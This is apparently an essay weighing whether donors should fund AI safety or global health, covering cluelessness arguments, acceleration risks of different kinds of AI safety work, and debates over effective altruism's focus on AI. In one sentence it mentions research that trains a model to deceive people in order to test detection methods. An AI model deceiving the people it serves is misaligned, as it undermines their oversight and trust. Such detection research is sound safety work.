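Uncertainty about the size of an effect is much easier to deal with than uncertainty about whether the effect is good or bad. If an AI grant will do either 5 or 15 units of good, it beats the health grant in both cases, and the donor doesn't need to know which is true. If it will do either 15 units of good or 15 of harm, the donor can't tell whether giving more would help.

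Philosophers call a severe form of this problem cluelessness. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates a harmless kind from a serious one. An example of the harmless kind is helping an old woman across the road, which slightly delays other people and so changes whom they meet, which children they conceive, and the rest of history. These effects don't fade, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. But we have no more reason to expect a murderous dictator if someone helps her than if they don't. These possibilities balance in advance, so they shouldn't affect the decision.

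Greaves thinks cluelessness is serious when there are good reasons to expect both large hidden benefits and large hidden harms from an action, and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety grants fit this description well. Researchers may learn how to control AI, but they may also make it more useful or reassure people too early. A donor can't settle this by treating benefit and harm as equally likely, because the reasons for expecting each are completely different.

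However, Greaves's example of serious cluelessness is a charity that gives out malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. Foreign health charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. Laing discusses another possible harm, that people saved by a charity will eat animals that have suffered. He thinks eggs may be a bigger problem than meat in Uganda. He asked the Forum to call this the "meat eating problem" instead of the "meat eater problem", to avoid blaming some of the poorest people on earth.

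A donor who moves money from AI to global health still can't tell whether the long-run effects will be good or bad overall. But the health grant has a large benefit that researchers have measured, while the AI grant's main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, is a guess.

One way to describe cluelessness is with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the chance that the AI grant helps could reasonably be anything from 0.45 to 0.65. With 10 units at stake, the AI grant is then worth between −1 and 3, while the health grant is worth 1. Greaves considers a lenient rule under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Under that rule, the donor may choose either grant. A stricter rule, which rejects any option that is worse than an alternative at even one probability in the range, would rule out both.

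Mogensen (2020) argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the lenient rule, the maximality rule, seems to conflict with many of effective altruism's priority rankings. A donor who accepts it can give to AI but can't claim that everyone else should. Better evidence could still settle the matter. If it narrowed the range to between 0.60 and 0.75, the AI grant would be worth at least 2 units and would clearly be the better choice.

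DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, goes much further. He argues that people are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions, across the whole future, that impartial concern for everyone gives them no reason to prefer any action over another. His argument would count against health grants as much as AI grants. He adds that values such as honesty and compassion could still guide people.

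Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, replies that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. People can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad, and an argument that implies otherwise probably contains a mistake. He suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run. A commenter objected that someone else could just as confidently guess that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. Chappell answered that no method can settle such disputes in advance, so people have to judge the claims themselves.

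Chappell's view seems more sensible as a guide to action. It also supports health grants more strongly than AI grants, because preventing a child's death from malaria is a much clearer good than publishing a research paper or meeting with a politician.

### Which AI work is most likely to speed things up

A donor doesn't have to judge AI safety as a whole. Schmied's list includes many ways in which the work could backfire, and they differ by kind of work. The ratings here are rough judgements:

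| Kind of work | How it could speed up AI | How else it could backfire | Risk of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at AI companies | Staff make the product better and attract other talented people | The company looks more careful than it is | Highest |
| Technical research elsewhere | Methods that make models safer may also make them more useful | Weak results create false confidence | Depends heavily on the project |
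| Evaluation | Tests give developers targets to aim for | A reassuring result encourages a risky release | Fairly low |
| Policy | Governments may decide to race | Bad laws, political division or too much power in a few hands | Usually low, but occasionally very high |
| Pause advocacy | Warnings attract ambitious people | Campaigners put off people who might have agreed | Lowest |

A comment on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* compares AI with research on dangerous viruses, where few effective altruists start companies in order to contain viruses better than their competitors do. The comparison is a good argument against founding another AI company, but a weaker one against taking safety jobs at existing companies, since a laboratory that already handles dangerous viruses should employ someone to keep them contained.

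Donors rarely pay the salaries of people at AI companies, but they do pay for training programmes that lead to such jobs. Oliver Habryka suggests asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. This is a useful test, and funders could apply it by asking programmes where their graduates work and what they do.

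Karnofsky thinks technical work has become easier to judge, because researchers now have many concrete problems and can tell whether they have solved them. For example, they can train a model to deceive people and then test ways to catch it. But success at such a task doesn't show that the world is safer, just as RLHF doing what its inventors wanted didn't show that it had made the world safer.

Policy work can go wrong in more serious ways. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* thought that calls for an arms race with China or for airstrikes on data centres were very likely increasing the risk of extinction. Ngo fears that warnings about AI will attract ambitious politicians, as they once attracted founders. Grants for incident reporting or independent testing are much less risky in this way than grants to persuade a government that it must win the AI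 race.

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks people worry too much about the downsides of speaking plainly. ControlAI, the campaign group he describes, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Those are good results for a small group, and they don't suggest that the campaign sped up AI. But politicians can sign a statement without passing a law, so the main risk for a donor is that the money achieves nothing.

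Pause advocacy and evaluation therefore seem the safest choices for a donor whose main worry is acceleration. Michael Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, favours a pause, but he also worries that AI that serves humans well could still be terrible for animals, and he once hesitated to give to any AI safety organisation for that reason. For donors who care mostly about animals, work on how AI will treat animals may be a better choice than ordinary safety research or a health grant.

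### Whether the movement should concentrate on AI

According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), some people think effective altruism will fade away now that AI safety is its own field, and are happy to let it. MacAskill often meets this view at Constellation, the office shared by AI safety groups. Others want the movement to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill proposes that it instead help the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, including by working on neglected questions such as AI's own welfare, character and power to persuade. This would broaden the movement's AI work but keep AI at the centre.

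In the discussion of the AI bubble, one participant argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the movement's current spending on it. The critic of warlike proposals replied that AI safety could still be harmful in expectation if it takes resources from nuclear disarmament or better international relations. This confuses a harmful grant with a poor choice, one that does some good but less than another grant would have done. The 10% figure isn't enough to justify the spending either, because spending on a large problem is worthwhile only if it helps.

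A more optimistic argument on the Forum is that the early interest in AI may pay for global health work, since Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away so much money. If they keep their promises, their donations could be one of the largest benefits of the movement's involvement in AI. But the money comes from the company that critics blame for the race, and a new grant for safety research won't increase those donations.

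*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wants to rebuild local groups where people learn to compare problems for themselves. One reader, who doesn't work on AI, replied that there was less and less reason to take part. At conferences, this reader mostly met people who couldn't help with non-AI projects, and some who looked down on them.

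AI hasn't taken money away from other causes overall, though small projects may still find it harder to get grants. The reader also said that funding for these causes had "dried up", but after another user gave some figures, admitted to overstating this a bit and thought they were both partly right. Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it planned to give GiveWell for 2026, even before its much larger gift in July. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024. The EA Animal Welfare Fund had raised over $10 million in a year and was aiming for $20 million.

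The stronger part of the reader's complaint concerns people who don't work on AI, whom the reader described as "the very people most well-equipped to help EA course-correct". They have no AI career to protect, and many are used to asking for evidence that a programme works. Laing, for example, usefully challenged the claim that the OpenAI grant was worth a little acceleration. If people like him leave as the movement's money for AI grows, fewer members will be willing to say when a grant looks like a mistake.
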